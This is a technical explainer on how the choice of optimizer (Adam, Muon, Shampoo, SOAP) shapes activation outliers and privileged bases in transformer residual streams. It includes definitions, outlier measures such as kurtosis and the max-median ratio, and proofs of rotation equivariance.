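# How the choice of optimizer shapes activation outliers and learned representations

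## Coordinates, privileged bases and outliers: definitions and measures

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, represents each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) as a long vector of numbers. Each layer updates this vector, and the model uses the final version to predict the next token. In trained transformers, a handful of coordinates hold values far larger than the rest, called activation outliers. These tend to appear in the same few coordinates whatever the input. They cause practical problems because a number format with few bits cannot represent very large and very small values together.

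Nothing in the transformer's equations gives any coordinate of that vector a special role, so researchers suspect that outliers come from training, and above all from the optimizer, the rule that converts the gradient of the training loss into changes to the weights. Adam, for years the default optimizer for language models, gives each weight its own step size. Newer optimizers such as Muon, Shampoo and SOAP compute their steps from whole weight matrices. Researchers still disagree on some points, including how much reducing outliers helps in practice and what else in a network changes with the optimizer.

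### The residual stream and the layers around it

A transformer's residual stream is the vector it carries from layer to layer for each token. Course notes from the Bau Lab trace the idea to Anthropic's essay *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) treats the stream as the main route by which the parts of a model communicate. The vector's width $d$ is 768 in some small models and several thousand in large ones. For a text of $n$ tokens, the vectors after a given layer form a table $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Each row is one token's vector, and each column is a channel, which is one coordinate across all the tokens.

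Two kinds of block work on the stream in alternation. An attention block lets each token take in information from earlier tokens; a feed-forward block processes each token by itself. Both follow the same pattern. A normalization layer rescales the vector, a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ reads it, a nonlinear operation $\phi$ transforms the result, and a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ writes back to the stream by addition:

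$$x_{\text{new}} = x + W_{\text{out}}\,\phi\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)\big).$$

An embedding matrix supplies the starting vector for each token, and after the last block an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token. This layout, with normalization before each block, is called the Pre-Norm transformer. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) find that most major language models use it. They also note that because each block adds its output to the stream, a large value from one block stays there until a later block subtracts it.

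Normalization layers come in several versions, and the differences matter for outliers. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, write the family in one formula:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x)=\frac{x-c\,\mu(x)}{s(x)}\odot\gamma+\beta,\qquad s(x)^2=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(x_i-c\,\mu(x)\big)^2.$$

Here $\mu(x)$ is the mean of the $d$ coordinates, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trainable vectors of gains and offsets. LayerNorm sets $c=1$, which subtracts the mean before rescaling. RMSNorm, used in the Llama models, sets $c=0$ and $\beta=0$, so it only divides the vector by its root-mean-square (RMS) size and applies the gains. Simple RMSNorm also fixes the gains at 1 and therefore only rescales every vector to length $\sqrt d$.

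### Why no coordinate should be special

An orthogonal matrix $Q$ is a rotation, perhaps combined with a reflection, that preserves all lengths and angles. In two dimensions, a 45-degree rotation sends the vector $(20, 0)$ to about $(14.1, 14.1)$, which has the same length but no single large coordinate.

Now rotate the whole residual stream, so that $Qx$ stands wherever $x$ stood. Matrices that write to the stream have to write in the new coordinates, so $W_{\text{out}}$ becomes $QW_{\text{out}}$. Matrices that read from it have to undo the rotation, so $W_{\text{in}}$ becomes $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$. Simple RMSNorm needs no adjustment, because $Qx$ is exactly as long as $x$ and therefore $\mathrm{Norm}(Qx)=Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)$. The block then computes

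$$Qx + QW_{\text{out}}\,\phi\big(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)\big)=Q\,x_{\text{new}}.$$

Inside the block, $Q^\top Q$ cancels, so the nonlinear operation receives the same inputs as before and the block's output is the old output, rotated. The same happens in every later block, and the adjusted unembedding matrix removes $Q$ at the end. The predictions are therefore identical, although every coordinate along the way has changed. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT*. Because the blocks add their outputs to one common stream, the same $Q$ must be used throughout the network. *ARO* (2026), a paper on matrix optimizers, therefore describes this as a global symmetry across layers.

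Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, start from a broader version of the argument, in which any full-rank linear change of coordinates leaves the model's function unchanged. This is too broad for a model with normalization layers, because a map that stretches some directions also changes the length by which the layer divides. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) therefore replaces general invertible matrices with orthogonal ones where its proofs account for normalization.

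LayerNorm breaks rotational symmetry in two further ways, through its centring step and its gains. Centring singles out the all-ones direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. That direction weights every coordinate equally, so centring gives no reason why channel 381 should grow and channel 382 should not. The gains, however, scale each coordinate separately, and after a rotation they no longer do. This is easy to fix in a finished model. Ashkboos and colleagues multiply the gains into the next reading matrix and the mean subtraction into the preceding writing matrix, which leaves a network with plain normalization that can be rotated. *QuaRot* (2024) also absorbs the gains before it rotates. During training, the gains remain separate parameters, one for each coordinate, and *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) counts them among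 the objects that a rotation cannot absorb. The two positions are compatible because the gains do not enlarge the set of functions that the network can compute, but they do give the training process parameters that are aligned with the axes.

The symmetry also holds in practice. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a single shared gain, multiplied all its matrices by a random rotation or its inverse, and measured the test loss again. The loss rose from a baseline of about 3.02 nats by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. Ashkboos and colleagues used the same symmetry to shrink Llama-2 70B. They rotated the model towards its principal components and cut the least important ones, which removed up to 25% of the parameters while keeping 99% of the model's zero-shot accuracy.

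If the axes are arbitrary, a strong signal should lie along an arbitrary direction and spread over all $d$ coordinates, with roughly $1/\sqrt d$ of its size in each. At the width of 1,280 used in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, a signal of length 60 would put less than 2 into a typical coordinate. A channel that holds 60 while its neighbours stay below 1 is therefore a sign that something has broken the symmetry between directions.

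### Two ways for a basis to become privileged

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or the training process treats differently from arbitrary directions.

The architecture itself privileges a basis inside the feed-forward block, because the nonlinearity acts separately on each hidden unit between $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it maps $(1,-1)$ to $(1,0)$. If $(1,-1)$ is first rotated by 45 degrees to $(\sqrt2, 0)$, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$ instead of $(1,0)$. The rotation has therefore changed the function. Reordering the hidden units and their weights doesn't change it, and *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses such a reordering here in its proof. Inside attention, the proof can rotate queries and keys together, because attention scores depend only on their inner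 products. There is thus a reason to treat a hidden unit as a natural unit of the computation that doesn't apply to a residual-stream channel.

Training may also create a privileged basis. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes a residual stream that starts with no rotational preference and acquires one during training, as the statistics of particular axes come to differ systematically from the rest. This is consistent with the theorem. A network and its rotated copy compute the same function, but an update rule that acts on weights entry by entry changes them differently, so they stop being rotations of each other. Elhage and colleagues came to suspect Adam for this reason after training models with built-in rotations.

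### The first reports

Outliers first attracted notice in BERT, an older language model from Google. In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues and, separately, Luo and colleagues described dimensions that stood out in the model. According to *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Kovaleva and colleagues defined an outlier as an unusually large weight or bias in the last element of a layer (LayerNorm in BERT, the final feed-forward matrix in GPT-2), and an outlier dimension as one where such parameters recur across layers. The 2022 paper also requires that setting the dimension's LayerNorm weights and biases to zero (24 numbers in BERT-base) markedly reduce accuracy on a language-inference task.

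*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), the report of outliers that drew wide attention, came from work on quantization, the storage of a model's numbers in fewer bits. It examined models of up to 13 billion parameters from OpenAI, Meta and EleutherAI and found feature dimensions with values up to 20 times larger than in any other dimension. In an example from Dettmers's blog post *llm int8 and emergent features* (2022), an outlier channel has the values −60, −45, −51, −35, −20 and −67 across successive tokens, while each token's other coordinates mostly stay below 1.

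In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues counted about 150,000 outliers in a sequence of 2,048 tokens, all in just 6 dimensions. The trained model depends on these outliers, whatever caused them to align with the axes. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 600 to 1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for the same number of random dimensions.

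Outliers seemed to spread abruptly as models grew. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected tokens from 35% to 75%. The same growth was smooth when plotted against perplexity, and Dettmers and colleagues concluded that it already begins in small models. Elhage and colleagues later confirmed that a 200-million-parameter model has enough outliers to study. This matters for comparing optimizers, because few groups can afford to train a 7-billion-parameter model several times.

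### Outlier features, massive activations, attention sinks and large weights

Researchers use the word "outlier" for several phenomena that often occur together, and conflating them leads to mistakes about their causes.

An outlier feature is a whole channel whose activations are much larger than those of other channels in the same layer, across many tokens. A massive activation is a single enormous value at one token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named the phenomenon and defines it as an activation with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the paper reports at most four at a time, in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest measured 2,622, against a median of 0.2. Setting the four to zero destroyed the model's performance, but replacing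 them with their average values left perplexity on a Wikipedia-based test unchanged at 5.47, so they act as constants regardless of the input.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace these outliers to one or two early feed-forward blocks. The outliers then remain in the residual stream until late blocks add values of opposite sign. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) reports an example in LLaMA2-13B, where channel 4743 of the first token holds about −1,211 in the early layers, and values of +415 and +824 appear in the same channel and token in the last two layers.

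The definitions allow a channel to be an outlier feature and also hold massive activations, so the overlap should be checked in each model. In LLaMA2-7B and 13B, Sun, Chen and colleagues identified 10 and 25 outlier features, respectively, by Dettmers's criteria, and none of them held massive activations. The separation is less clear in GPT2-Medium, where Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, show channels that are large at every token and most extreme at the first.

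An attention sink is a matter of attention weights, not of activation size. It occurs when a head, one of the parallel units of an attention block, directs most of its attention to a token that carries little information, usually the first. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, who coined the term, blame the softmax function, which forces the attention weights of each query to sum to one: a head with nothing useful to look at must still put its attention somewhere. When they let Llama-2-13B remember only the most recent 1,024 tokens, perplexity jumped to 5,158; with the first four tokens kept in memory it was 5.40. Four line breaks in place of those tokens did nearly as well, at 5.60, so position matters here and meaning hardly does. A common score for the strength of a sink is the average share of attention that the first token receives,

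$$s_{\text{sink}}=\frac{1}{HT}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}A^{h}_{t,1},$$

where $A^{h}_{t,1}$ is the attention that token $t$ pays to the first token in head $h$, with $H$ heads and $T$ tokens.

Massive activations and attention sinks tend to occur on the same tokens, and Sun, Chen and colleagues argued that massive activations cause the sinks. Later interventions only partly support this claim. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the massive activations of LLaMA-3.2-1B by altering one channel of the first token, and the sink score in the next block fell from 0.89 to about 0.46, which is still a lot of attention for one token. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites an experiment in which weakening the gradient on one path through attention suppressed massive activations while the sinks persisted. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that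 either can be removed without harming language modelling, and they attribute their usual co-occurrence to the Pre-Norm layout.

Outlier features are even less closely tied to attention sinks. Kaul and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with a softmax that lets attention weights sum to less than one. The first token's share of attention fell from 46% to 4%, but the large channels remained. Removing sinks by changing attention is therefore no evidence about what causes outlier features, and removing outlier features by changing the optimizer is no evidence about what causes sinks.

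Finally, large weights are parameters, so they exist before any token enters the model. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) counts single entries beyond four standard deviations of their matrix. It also counts entire rows or columns, each corresponding to one residual-stream dimension, whose length is more than four standard deviations above the mean. Large weights are closely related to large activations. Kaul and colleagues found the largest weights of their models exactly where matrices act on the outlier channels, for example in the row of a writing matrix that feeds such a channel. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found abnormally large entries in the feed-forward matrices that create massive activations. This link makes the optimizer a plausible cause of large activations, because an optimizer does not change activations directly but can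 make some weights grow more than others.

### How to measure outliers

The oldest measure is a threshold. Dettmers and colleagues call a dimension an outlier feature if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. They chose 6 because 8-bit arithmetic stopped doing damage once they handled everything above that magnitude separately, and they set the other two limits so that their smallest model would show a single outlier. Elhage and colleagues simplified the rule to any single value beyond ±6 and found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 channels in a typical layer exceeded it at least once. They report similar results over a wide range of thresholds in their own models. A threshold of 6 is harder to justify when comparing models, because doubling the residual stream raises the count of outliers even though the next normalization layer would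 erase the difference. Measures that ignore overall scale avoid this problem.

Per-token kurtosis takes the vector of one token and asks how heavy the tails of its $d$ coordinates are:

$$\kappa(x)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_{j}(x_j-\mu)^4}{\Big(\frac1d\sum_{j}(x_j-\mu)^2\Big)^2},\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_j x_j.$$

Researchers average the kurtosis over many tokens. Elhage and colleagues argue that it should equal 3 if the basis is arbitrary, because each feature of the text would then point in a random direction. One can draw a random direction by sampling $d$ independent numbers $g_1,\dots,g_d$ from a standard Gaussian and dividing them all by the length of the resulting vector. Dividing by a common factor doesn't change the kurtosis, so it equals that of Gaussian samples, $\mathbb{E}[g^4]/\mathbb{E}[g^2]^2 = 3/1 = 3$. A real activation vector is a weighted sum of many such features, and a sum of Gaussian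 variables is again Gaussian, so the value stays at 3. The trained model's values were far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied one fixed random rotation to the same stored activations, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3, which is a good check that the measure responds to the axes and to nothing else about the vectors.

A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the axes are privileged, but activations in a privileged basis can also have a kurtosis of 3. This would happen if every channel carried a separate, meaningful quantity that followed a Gaussian distribution. Elhage and colleagues mention this possibility but think it unlikely to matter much, since they expect real features to be sparse (mostly near zero and occasionally large).

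The upper limit of $\kappa$ depends on the width, and $\kappa$ comes close to $d$ when one coordinate dominates the vector completely. Kaul and colleagues model a hidden state as one large value plus Gaussian noise and conclude that kurtosis grows in proportion to the width. This holds as long as the large value makes up most of the vector's length. The same kurtosis therefore need not indicate equally strong outliers in a narrow and a wide model.

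Channel kurtosis, the main measure of He and colleagues, averages over tokens before it compares channels. With $s_j$ as the RMS size of channel $j$ over $n$ tokens,

$$s_j=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}X_{ij}^2},\qquad \mathrm{Kurt}(X)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_{j}s_j^4}{\Big(\frac1d\sum_{j}s_j^2\Big)^2}.$$

Channel kurtosis equals 1 when all channels have the same size and approaches $d$ when a single channel outweighs the rest, so 3 is not its neutral value, although it is for single tokens. The order of averaging can change the result drastically. If every token activates exactly one channel, and all channels are active equally often, each token's vector is as uneven as possible and the per-token kurtosis is close to $d$. The channel kurtosis is 1, which is correct because this code has no outlier features, even though it is perfectly aligned with the axes.

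He and colleagues also use the max-median ratio (MMR), which stays close to the practical worry about numbers of unequal size:

$$\mathrm{MMR}(X)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\max_j|X_{ij}|}{\mathrm{median}_j|X_{ij}|}.$$

Its minimum is 1, when all coordinates have the same magnitude. Random variation alone raises it well above that, to about 5 for 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates.

A small calculation shows how these measures behave. Take 1,000 uncorrelated channels, one with an RMS size of 20 and the others with 1. The mean of $s_j^2$ is $(400+999)/1000=1.399$, the mean of $s_j^4$ is $(160{,}000+999)/1000\approx161$, and the channel kurtosis is $161/1.399^2\approx82$. Now apply a random rotation. If $q_j$ is the component of the old outlier axis along the new axis $j$, the new channel has a mean square of $1+399\,q_j^2$. The $q_j^2$ add up to 1, so they average 1/1000, and the mean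 of $s_j^2$ is still 1.399. The mean of $s_j^4$, however, falls to about 2.27, because no new channel gets more than a small share of the old outlier. The channel kurtosis drops to $2.27/1.957\approx1.2$. If the channels are also Gaussian, the other two measures follow:

| Measure | Before the rotation | After the rotation | Gaussian channels of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel kurtosis | 82 | 1.2 | 1 |
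| Mean per-token kurtosis | 86 | 3 | 3 |
| MMR | 24 | 5 | 5 |

The signal itself is as strong after the rotation as before. Only its alignment with the axes has gone.

Massive activations can distort some of these measures much more than others. If the value of 2,622 from LLaMA2-7B occurs at one token in a text of 4,096, it alone gives its channel an RMS size of $2622/\sqrt{4096}\approx41$. The channel then raises channel kurtosis as a huge outlier channel would, although it is unremarkable at the other 4,095 tokens. The MMR and per-token kurtosis change much less because they are computed for each token and then averaged. The MMR rises by only about 3, and in a model 4,096 channels wide the mean per-token kurtosis can rise by no more than about 1. When a new optimizer lowers channel kurtosis, it may therefore have changed the outlier features or a few massive activations at the first token.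 If the MMR and per-token kurtosis barely change, the massive activations are the more likely explanation.

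## Which optimizers treat the coordinates as special

Suppose someone trains a transformer and its rotated copy on the same data in the same order. The two networks produce the same outputs at every step under plain gradient descent, as *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) points out, but not under Adam. For other optimizers, a few lines of algebra usually show whether the outputs stay the same.

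### The update rules

Each rule below updates one $m \times n$ weight matrix $W$. The gradient $G_t$ at step $t$ has the same shape as $W$, and each entry is the derivative of the loss with respect to the corresponding weight. The learning rate $\eta$ scales each step.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a random batch of data and moves against it, usually with momentum:

$$M_t=\beta M_{t-1}+G_t,\qquad W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta M_t.$$

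The momentum matrix $M_t$ accumulates past gradients, and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, determines how slowly old ones fade.

Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its entrywise square:

$$M_t=\beta_1M_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)G_t,\qquad S_t=\beta_2S_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)\,G_t\odot G_t,$$

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,\frac{\hat M_t}{\sqrt{\hat S_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The square root and the division also act on each entry separately, so each weight moves by its average gradient divided by the typical size of its gradients. This is diagonal preconditioning, in which every parameter has its own step size. The hats mark a correction, $\hat M_t=M_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat S_t=S_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$, for the fact that both averages start at zero, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. AdamW, the usual variant, also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. AdaFactor saves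 memory by estimating the entries of $S_t$ from its row and column sums.

At Adam's first step, the bias-corrected averages equal the gradient $G_1$ and its elementwise square, so Adam divides each entry of $G_1$ by its own magnitude (plus $\epsilon$), which leaves little more than its sign. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, therefore analyse sign descent, $W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(G_t)$, as a simple stand-in for Adam.

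Shampoo also takes into account how the gradients of different weights vary together. Doing this in full would require a matrix with one row and one column per weight, which for a 768 × 3,072 weight matrix means about 5.6 trillion entries. Gupta, Koren and Singer (2018), in *Shampoo*, replaced it with one matrix for the rows and one for the columns, about 10 million entries altogether:

$$A_t=A_{t-1}+G_tG_t^\top,\qquad B_t=B_{t-1}+G_t^\top G_t,\qquad W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,A_t^{-1/4}\,G_t\,B_t^{-1/4}.$$

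Both matrices start as a small multiple of the identity. The power $A_t^{-1/4}$ keeps the eigenvectors of $A_t$ and changes each eigenvalue $\lambda$ to $\lambda^{-1/4}$. Shampoo therefore shortens the step along eigenvectors where gradients have been large and lengthens it along the others. These eigenvectors are usually mixtures of many rows or columns.

SOAP runs Adam in Shampoo's eigenbasis. If the columns of $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the eigenvectors of $A_t$ and $B_t$, SOAP expresses the gradient in those directions, applies Adam's rule to the resulting entries, and converts the step back:

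$$G'_t=E_A^\top G_tE_B,\qquad W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,E_A\,\mathrm{Adam}(G'_t)\,E_B^\top.$$

Here $\mathrm{Adam}(G'_t)$ is the ratio $\hat M_t/(\sqrt{\hat S_t}+\epsilon)$, with both averages in the eigenbasis.

Muon starts from SGD's momentum and replaces it with the nearest semi-orthogonal matrix. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition $M_t=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with positive entries, the nonzero singular values. Muon sets all of these to one:

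$$O_t=UV^\top,\qquad W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,O_t.$$

In practice, Muon never computes the decomposition. It divides $M_t$ by its Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of all squared entries) and repeats a Newton–Schulz step a few times:

$$X_{j+1}=\gamma_1X_j+\gamma_2\,(X_jX_j^\top)X_j+\gamma_3\,(X_jX_j^\top)^2X_j.$$

Each step leaves the singular vectors unchanged and changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $\gamma_1\sigma+\gamma_2\sigma^3+\gamma_3\sigma^5$. With $\gamma_1=1.5$, $\gamma_2=-0.5$ and $\gamma_3=0$, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four steps. Stopping early gives an orthogonalized update whose singular values are close to, but not exactly, one.

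### Rotation equivariance

An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if, for any orthogonal matrices $R$ and $Q$, rewriting the weights $W$ as $RWQ^\top$ turns its step $\Delta W$ into $R\,\Delta W\,Q^\top$. It then makes the same change whichever rotated coordinates the weights are written in. Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, call this bi-orthogonal equivariance, while much of the literature uses the term "rotation-invariant". The definition needs rotations on both sides because the residual stream's channels correspond to the columns of a matrix that reads from the stream and to the rows of a matrix that writes to it.

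*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) uses a stronger definition that flattens all the weights into one vector and allows any rotation of that vector. SGD satisfies this too, but Muon doesn't. For example, rotating the four entries of a 2 × 2 identity gradient can produce a gradient with a single nonzero entry, $\sqrt2$. Muon's step has length $\sqrt2$ for the identity and length 1 for the rotated gradient, so the two steps can't be rotations of each other. This failure is harmless here because rotating the residual stream only multiplies whole matrices from the left or right.

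Every proof starts from the gradient in the new coordinates. A small change $D$ to the weights in these coordinates corresponds to the change $R^\top DQ$ in the old ones. The loss changes by the inner product of the old gradient $G$ with $R^\top DQ$, which equals the inner product of $RGQ^\top$ with $D$. The new gradient is therefore $RGQ^\top$.

This nearly completes the proof for SGD. Momentum is a weighted sum of past gradients, so it becomes $RM_tQ^\top$, and the step transforms the same way.

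For exact Muon, rotate the momentum and regroup the factors:

$$RM_tQ^\top=RU\,\Sigma\,V^\top Q^\top=(RU)\,\Sigma\,(QV)^\top.$$

The columns of $RU$ and $QV$ are still orthonormal, so this is a singular value decomposition with unchanged singular values. Setting those values to one gives $(RU)(QV)^\top=R\,O_t\,Q^\top$. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that any fixed number of Newton–Schulz iterations preserves this equivariance, even if the iteration isn't run to completion. Rotation leaves the Frobenius norm unchanged, and in a product such as $XX^\top X$ the inner rotations cancel, leaving $R\,XX^\top X\,Q^\top$.

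For Shampoo, the row matrix becomes

$$\sum RG_tQ^\top QG_t^\top R^\top=RA_tR^\top,$$

and the column matrix likewise becomes $QB_tQ^\top$. Their initial values, multiples of the identity, don't change. Since $RA_tR^\top$ has the eigenvalues of $A_t$ and rotated eigenvectors, its inverse fourth root is $RA_t^{-1/4}R^\top$, and the step is

$$\big(RA_t^{-1/4}R^\top\big)\big(RG_tQ^\top\big)\big(QB_t^{-1/4}Q^\top\big)=R\,\big(A_t^{-1/4}G_tB_t^{-1/4}\big)\,Q^\top.$$

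Singh notes that a single Shampoo step, without the initial multiple of the identity, gives the same update as Muon. The step multiplies each singular value $\sigma$ of the gradient by $\sigma^{-1/2}$ twice, which leaves 1. The two optimizers differ on later steps because Shampoo sums statistics over all past steps, while Muon only averages gradients.

SOAP is equivariant on the condition that its eigenvectors rotate along with the weights. If $E_A$ becomes $RE_A$ and $E_B$ becomes $QE_B$, then

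$$(RE_A)^\top\,RG_tQ^\top\,(QE_B)=E_A^\top G_tE_B.$$

The inner Adam works on the same numbers in both runs, so once its steps are converted back, the two updates differ only by the rotations. This match can fail in two ways. When several eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors is valid, and the one a numerical routine returns can depend on the original coordinates. An implementation might also leave one side of the matrix unrotated to save computation, so that Adam's entrywise rule acts on that side's original channels. Updating the eigenvectors only every few steps preserves the match, because both runs use the same outdated basis up to rotation. The arbitrary signs and order of the eigenvectors don't matter either, as long as the running averages change with them. *Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that Adam is equivariant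 to reordering coordinates and flipping their signs.

### Why Adam fails

Take two parameters with the gradient $(1,\,0.1)$. Sign descent moves them by $(1,1)$, leaving out the learning rate and the overall minus sign. Now compute the same step in axes rotated by 45 degrees:

| Step of the calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient in the original axes | (1, 0.1) |
| Gradient in the rotated axes | (0.78, −0.64) |
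| Sign of each coordinate | (1, −1) |
| The same step, back in the original axes | (1.41, 0) |

The loss and the gradient are the same in both calculations, but one step moves both parameters equally and the other leaves the second parameter unchanged. SGD gives $(1,\,0.1)$ in both cases. Muon, applied to the two parameters as a one-row matrix, gives $(0.995,\,0.0995)$ in both cases, because the only singular value of a single row is its length, which Muon sets to one.

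Adam loses the rotational symmetry because it sets each parameter's step size using that parameter's squared gradients. The squares are $(1,\,0.01)$ in the original axes and about $(0.605,\,0.405)$ in the rotated ones. They sum to 1.01 in both cases, but the rotation changes how that sum is split between the parameters, which changes their step sizes.

An optimizer does not treat the coordinates as special if it scales its steps using only the sum of the squared gradient components. *VectorAdam for Rotation Equivariant Geometry Optimization* (2022) keeps one second-moment value for each vector, and Singh's "scalar-Adam" keeps one for all parameters. Both are rotation-equivariant, so an optimizer can adapt step sizes to past gradients without privileging the axes. The problem arises when it adapts them separately for each coordinate.

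An optimizer that applies a fixed function $\phi$ to every entry of the gradient is equivariant under rotation only if $\phi$ is linear. To show this, Singh rotates a row $(x,0)$ by an angle $\theta$, so its first entry becomes $x\cos\theta$. Equivariance then requires $\phi(x\cos\theta)=\phi(x)\cos\theta$ for every angle. Sign descent and the first step of Adam use nonlinear functions, so they are not equivariant. Singh checks AdaFactor separately because its divisors combine several entries. Rotating the columns preserves the row sums of squared gradients but not the column sums.

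Sign descent takes the step that lowers the loss most, to first order, without moving any single weight by more than $\eta$. The allowed steps form a cube whose corners depend on the choice of axes. Muon uses the same criterion but limits the step's largest singular value to $\eta$. Rotating a matrix from either side doesn't change its singular values, so Muon's set of allowed steps doesn't depend on the axes.

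According to *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024), Adam is equivariant to permutations of the coordinates but not to rotations. It therefore treats the coordinate axes differently from the directions between them, but does not favor one channel over another. If Adam causes an outlier, the random initialization and the data must still determine which channel holds it.

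### The difference in actual training

Singh tested these predictions on small transformers, using a related symmetry inside attention heads. A head's attention scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so applying the same rotation to both leaves the head's behaviour unchanged. Singh trained pairs of networks that initially differed only by such rotations. To measure how far two runs diverge from tiny numerical differences alone, Singh also trained pairs that differed by a perturbation of $10^{-7}$.

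The experiment trained two-layer models on addition modulo 47. After one Adam step, the rotated pair's outputs differed by about four orders of magnitude more than the perturbed pair's, and by the end of training the rotated pair's query–key products differed by 56%. With SGD or scalar-Adam, the rotated pairs never differed more than the perturbed pairs. With Muon, the rotated pairs diverged later in training, but the perturbed pairs diverged by the same amount, which suggests numerical instability rather than a flaw in the proof.

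This is good evidence that the algebra describes real optimizers, including Muon, whose orthogonalization is approximate. But it covers only the coordinates inside a head, not the size of residual-stream channels.

### From the optimizer to the residual stream

The argument that an equivariant optimizer should not produce axis-aligned outliers rests on three premises:

1. The optimizer is rotation-equivariant for all weights that read from or write to the residual stream.
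2. The initialization is rotation-invariant, so a set of starting weights and its rotated copy are equally probable.
3. The architecture is symmetric, so rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices leaves the loss unchanged, as it does with simple RMSNorm.

If the training data and their order are fixed, the gradients of the rotated network are the rotated gradients of the original, because the architecture is symmetric under the rotation. The optimizer is equivariant, so its first step rotates too, and so does every later one. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) makes the same argument for gradient descent on rotated data, where the two sets of weights still differ only by the rotation after any number of steps. Both starting points were equally probable, so both trained networks are too. Therefore, for any outcome in which channel 381 holds a huge value,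 there is an equally probable outcome in which the same signal lies along any other direction.

The conclusion is about probabilities before training starts. No residual coordinate is favoured in advance, and for a given token, the direction of the residual vector over many random initializations is uniform. Per-token kurtosis should therefore be close to 3, as for any random direction. Channel kurtosis has a narrow range as well. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ are the mean squared activations along the principal directions of the stream, its expected value in a wide network is close to

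$$1+2\,\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}.$$

This is about 1 when the signal is spread evenly over many directions and at most 3 when it all lies in a single direction. A channel kurtosis of 80 would therefore be strong evidence that one of the premises is false.

This argument doesn't limit the size of a direction. Under Muon, a network may still develop one direction much larger than all the others, and may use it for the same purposes as an Adam-trained network uses an outlier channel, but Muon doesn't favor aligning that direction with an axis. If a massive activation pointed in a random direction, no single coordinate would stand out within that token's vector, but the whole vector would still be much larger than those of other tokens. A fall in kurtosis alone therefore can't distinguish a network without large directions from one whose large directions no longer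 lie along the axes. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ can, because a rotation doesn't change them.

Adam's lack of equivariance removes the guarantee against axis-aligned outliers, but it doesn't imply that they must appear or be as large as they are. Showing either requires experiments, or a mechanism by which entrywise step sizes make particular channels grow.

### How well real training runs meet the premises

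The premise about initialization is the easiest to satisfy. Independent Gaussian weights have a probability density that depends only on the sum of their squares, which rotations preserve. Another common choice, drawing each weight uniformly from an interval, is not exactly rotation-invariant, because the possible weight matrices fill a cube aligned with the axes. The effect should be small in a wide layer, because each output is a sum of hundreds of terms and is therefore nearly Gaussian.

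Routine additions to an optimizer do little to make it treat some coordinates differently from others. Weight decay multiplies the whole weight matrix by one number, and the learning-rate scaling in many Muon implementations depends only on the matrix's shape.

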